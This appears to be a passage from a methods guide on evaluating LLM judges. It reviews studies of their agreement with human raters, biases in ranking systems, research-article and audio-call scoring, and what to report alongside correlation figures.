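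Real judges show both outcomes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses on which a user had already voted. They measured agreement on single pairs with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They then compared the judges' rankings of the nine chatbots with the voters' ranking.

| Judge | κ on single pairs | Kendall's τ on the ranking | Chatbot pairs in the wrong order |
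|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 of 36 |

Haiku and Sonnet agreed with the voters about equally often on single pairs, but Sonnet put three times as many chatbots in the wrong order. The voters had placed three Anthropic chatbots last. Haiku favoured Anthropic's chatbots less than the voters did, while Sonnet, Opus and especially Luna favoured them more. This doesn't prove that those three judges were wrong, since voters may reward presentation over correctness. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have made its judgments worse.

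Han and Kim then tested how many verdicts each judge needed to reliably pick the voters' winner in 23 pairs of chatbots where voters had a clear favorite. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed 25 verdicts for 22 of the pairs. With up to 100 verdicts, Sonnet still failed on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. Requiring agreement with a second judge filtered out most of Luna's mistakes, but it didn't catch the one mistake Haiku and Flash-Lite made, because both made it.

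Older metrics have the same limitation. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) splits metrics' errors in ranking systems into bias and chance. In machine translation, BERTScore disagreed with the human ratings on 10.2% of system pairs. Bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points and variation between samples of text for 1.3, so an unlimited supply of translations would have reduced the disagreement very little. Human averages were unbiased but noisy, so the metrics could rank systems more accurately than people when human ratings were few or the systems were close in quality.

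Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, make the point with a formula for the variance of a system's benchmark score. In the simplest case, where one judge drawn from a panel scores one answer per question, it is

*variance of the score* = (*question* + *answer* + *residual* variance) ÷ number of questions + *judge* variance

For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, the first part was 0.016 and the second was 0.339. Doubling the number of questions would halve the first and leave the second unchanged. A judge that was equally strict with every system would not change the ranking, but these judges were stricter with some systems than with others. Qwen 2.5 7B's scores put itself in a tie for first place, while the other four judges placed it last.

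In repeated samples, a single judge chose a different top model than the full panel did 51% of the time. Rotating the five judges across the answers reduced this to 20% with the same number of calls. Because the panel average is the reference, the 20% does not measure any bias that all five judges share.

To detect whether a judge overrates some systems relative to others, a research team needs human ratings for items from every system. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) fit one curve to the data from all systems to convert a metric's scores to the human scale. For each system, they subtract the average human rating from the average that the curve predicts. Their measure is the largest of these differences minus the smallest.

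For XCOMET, a translation metric with a correlation of 0.65 with human scores for single segments, the gap was 2.8 points, although the human averages for the best and worst systems differed by only 4.5. The system that people ranked last of 15 came 12th under XCOMET. Part of the 2.8 would arise without any favouritism, because predictions from an imperfect metric pull every system's score towards the average, so the individual deviations and changes in rank are more informative than the single number.

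Averages sometimes correlate better with human ratings than individual scores do. *Scoring structured academic documents with large language models*, by Thelwall, Kousha and He, used a model to score case studies of how research had benefited society. The model's scores had a correlation with a proxy for expert scores of 0.37 for single case studies and 0.55 for averages for university departments.

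### Single decisions and thresholds

Such averaging isn't possible when the decision concerns one item. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.3 with quality, and it scores a story one standard deviation above average, the best estimate is that the story is only 0.3 standard deviations better than average. The 95% range for its true quality runs from −1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations, only 5% narrower than it would be without the score, and there is a 38% chance that the story is worse than average.

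Now suppose the magazine publishes the 20% of submissions that the judge scores highest. Only 33% of the published stories would belong to the true top 20%, compared with 20% if the magazine chose at random. A rejected author would have good reason to complain. The same scores could reasonably decide which stories an editor reads first, since a mistake would delay a story by only a few days.

With a fixed threshold, differences in how generously the judge and the panel score also matter. If the magazine accepted every story scoring at least 3.5, it would accept about 31% of the 120 stories using the panel's mean scores and 75% using the judge's. Raising the judge's threshold to 5 would reduce that to 10%, and no threshold would give a rate between 10% and 75% because the judge gives only whole numbers.

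### Model scores for 58 research articles

University departments make such decisions when they select articles for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of research. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) obtained confidential ratings of 58 articles from an information science department. Two colleagues had reviewed each article, and a senior team had agreed on one of four quality levels for it. ChatGPT-4o, a smaller version of it and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each article 30 times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

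From the published scores, Spearman's ρ is roughly 0.55 for ChatGPT-4o reading full texts and 0.45 for Gemini. The intervals are approximately 0.32 to 0.72 and 0.20 to 0.64, so the study can't establish which model is better. The department's staff had submitted their best work, which probably narrowed the range of quality and lowered both values.

Even a correlation of 0.55 is too low for decisions about single articles. ChatGPT-4o gave one article at the second-lowest level an average score of 3.77, higher than its averages for about half of the articles at the top level. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the articles, including some from each of the top three levels, a 3 in all 30 runs. The project page *Using Large Language Models to score journal articles for quality* recommends averaging at least five scores per article, but averaging can't separate articles that always get the same score.

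The written reviews help explain the mismatches. Reviewers thought one study would be useful only where it was done, whereas Gemini praised it as internationally excellent. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that models accept an article's own account of its importance, while experts also know what matters in their field. When ChatGPT-4o saw only the abstract, it sometimes criticised an article for leaving out details that were in the full text. Its scores still correlated about as well with the department's ratings, which suggests they depend more on general cues than on close evaluation.

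Writing style may be one such cue. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) compared simple features of abstracts with ChatGPT's scores and with one expert's scores, for 500 articles in each of six fields. Average sentence length correlated at 0.31 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.15 with the expert's in clinical medicine, and at 0.23 and 0.07 in public health.

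Noise could explain part of this difference, since ChatGPT's scores were averages over many runs and the expert's were single ratings. Noise alone could explain the gap only if the expert's reliability were about 0.24 in clinical medicine, which is possible, and 0.09 in public health, which is harder to believe.

A cue's correlation with scores can also change direction between fields. In a larger set of articles, longer abstracts correlated with lower ChatGPT scores in clinical medicine (−0.31) and higher ones in history (0.22). A baseline calculated across all fields could miss both correlations.

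Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models can't replace reviewers, and suggest two smaller roles. The first is choosing between articles that reviewers placed at the same level. The study doesn't test this, because its correlations come from differences between levels, and the models may be much worse at ranking articles within one. A wrong choice would do little harm if the articles really are equally good. The second role, flagging articles for another human review when the models' scores and the reviewers' ratings disagree, is safer because a person still makes the decision.

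### Audio judges and deliberately degraded clips

When human raters barely agree, correlation with their scores can't show much about a judge. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, which used recordings of customer-service calls handled by an AI agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three trained raters scored 209 recordings from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The recordings included 152 ordinary calls and 57 clips that the researchers had deliberately damaged.

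The paper concludes that Gemini behaves like a fourth human rater on five of the eight qualities, because its average correlation with a rater was within 0.07 of the raters' correlation with one another. But on those five qualities, the correlations between raters were only 0.01 to 0.17, so matching them is weak evidence of skill.

They also report that Gemini was within one point of the panel mean on at least 60% of recordings for six qualities. But the panel means were mostly above 4, so a program that always gave a 5 would also have been within one point most of the time. By their published counts, it would have been within one point more often than Gemini on four qualities, including the pronunciation of names and numbers (91% for the program against 67% for Gemini) and the handling of accents (97% against 92%).

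On audio clarity, the raters agreed about which clips were damaged, but hardly at all about which ordinary calls sounded clearer. Their ratings correlated at 0.47 with one another and at 0.25 with Gemini's. Without the damaged clips, these correlations fell to 0.07 and 0.04, so no judge could do well at ranking ordinary calls against such ratings.

The damaged clips provide better evidence because the researchers know what they changed. They copied good-quality recordings, added one defect to each copy, and checked whether the score fell by at least one point.

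| Defect | Quality | Panel mean fell | Gemini's score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Audio clarity | 8 of 8 clips | 8 of 8 |
| Clipping (the loudest peaks cut off) | Audio clarity | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Clipping | Natural delivery | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lower sampling rate | Audio clarity | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Added noise | Pronunciation of names and numbers | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Across all six defects and eight qualities, only the two 8-to-0 differences pass a strict paired test. The first is plainly a failure of the judge, because clipping makes audio less clear. The second is debatable, because noise makes a name harder to hear but doesn't change how the agent pronounced it. The 4-to-0 result for natural delivery may be partly chance, since Gemini's scores vary between runs. Scoring the undamaged recordings twice would show how often a score drops by a point when the audio hasn't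 changed.

Sayyad and colleagues suggest that a company send a call to human raters whenever Gemini scores its clarity below 4. That rule would miss clipping, so they also recommend a simple program that detects clipping directly from the signal. The rule also might not work with a different model. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the recordings about as well as 2.5 Flash, with a correlation of 0.20 for clarity, but its average clarity score was 2.81, compared with the raters' 4.33. The same threshold would therefore send far more calls to human raters.

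### What to report beside ρ

The right-hand column gives the values for the magazine's constructed study. The magazine would need more data before using the judge for any purpose marked "not tested".

| Report | Reason | Magazine's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items and confidence interval | shows how far chance could have moved ρ | 120 stories, 0.04 to 0.39 |
| Raters per item, reliability and ceiling | separates the raters' noise from the judge's errors | 3 readers, 0.50, 0.71 |
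| Pairs in the right order and pairs tied | puts ρ in practical terms | 57%, 49% |
| Mean difference and ratio of standard deviations | reveals errors of level and spread | +0.75 points, 0.72 |
| ρ within categories, with intervals | reveals the effect of pooling | 0.20 on average |
| A trivial baseline, and ρ controlled for it | reveals shortcuts such as length | 0.27, 0.08 |
| Scores for deliberately damaged items | tests validity without relying on the raters' agreement | not tested |
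| For choosing between drafts: correlation within prompts and share of possible gain | the overall ρ can be much higher | not tested |
| For ranking systems: mean difference for each system | averaging doesn't remove favouritism | not tested |
| For thresholds: share accepted by the judge and by the panel | ρ ignores the level of the scores | 75%, 31% |
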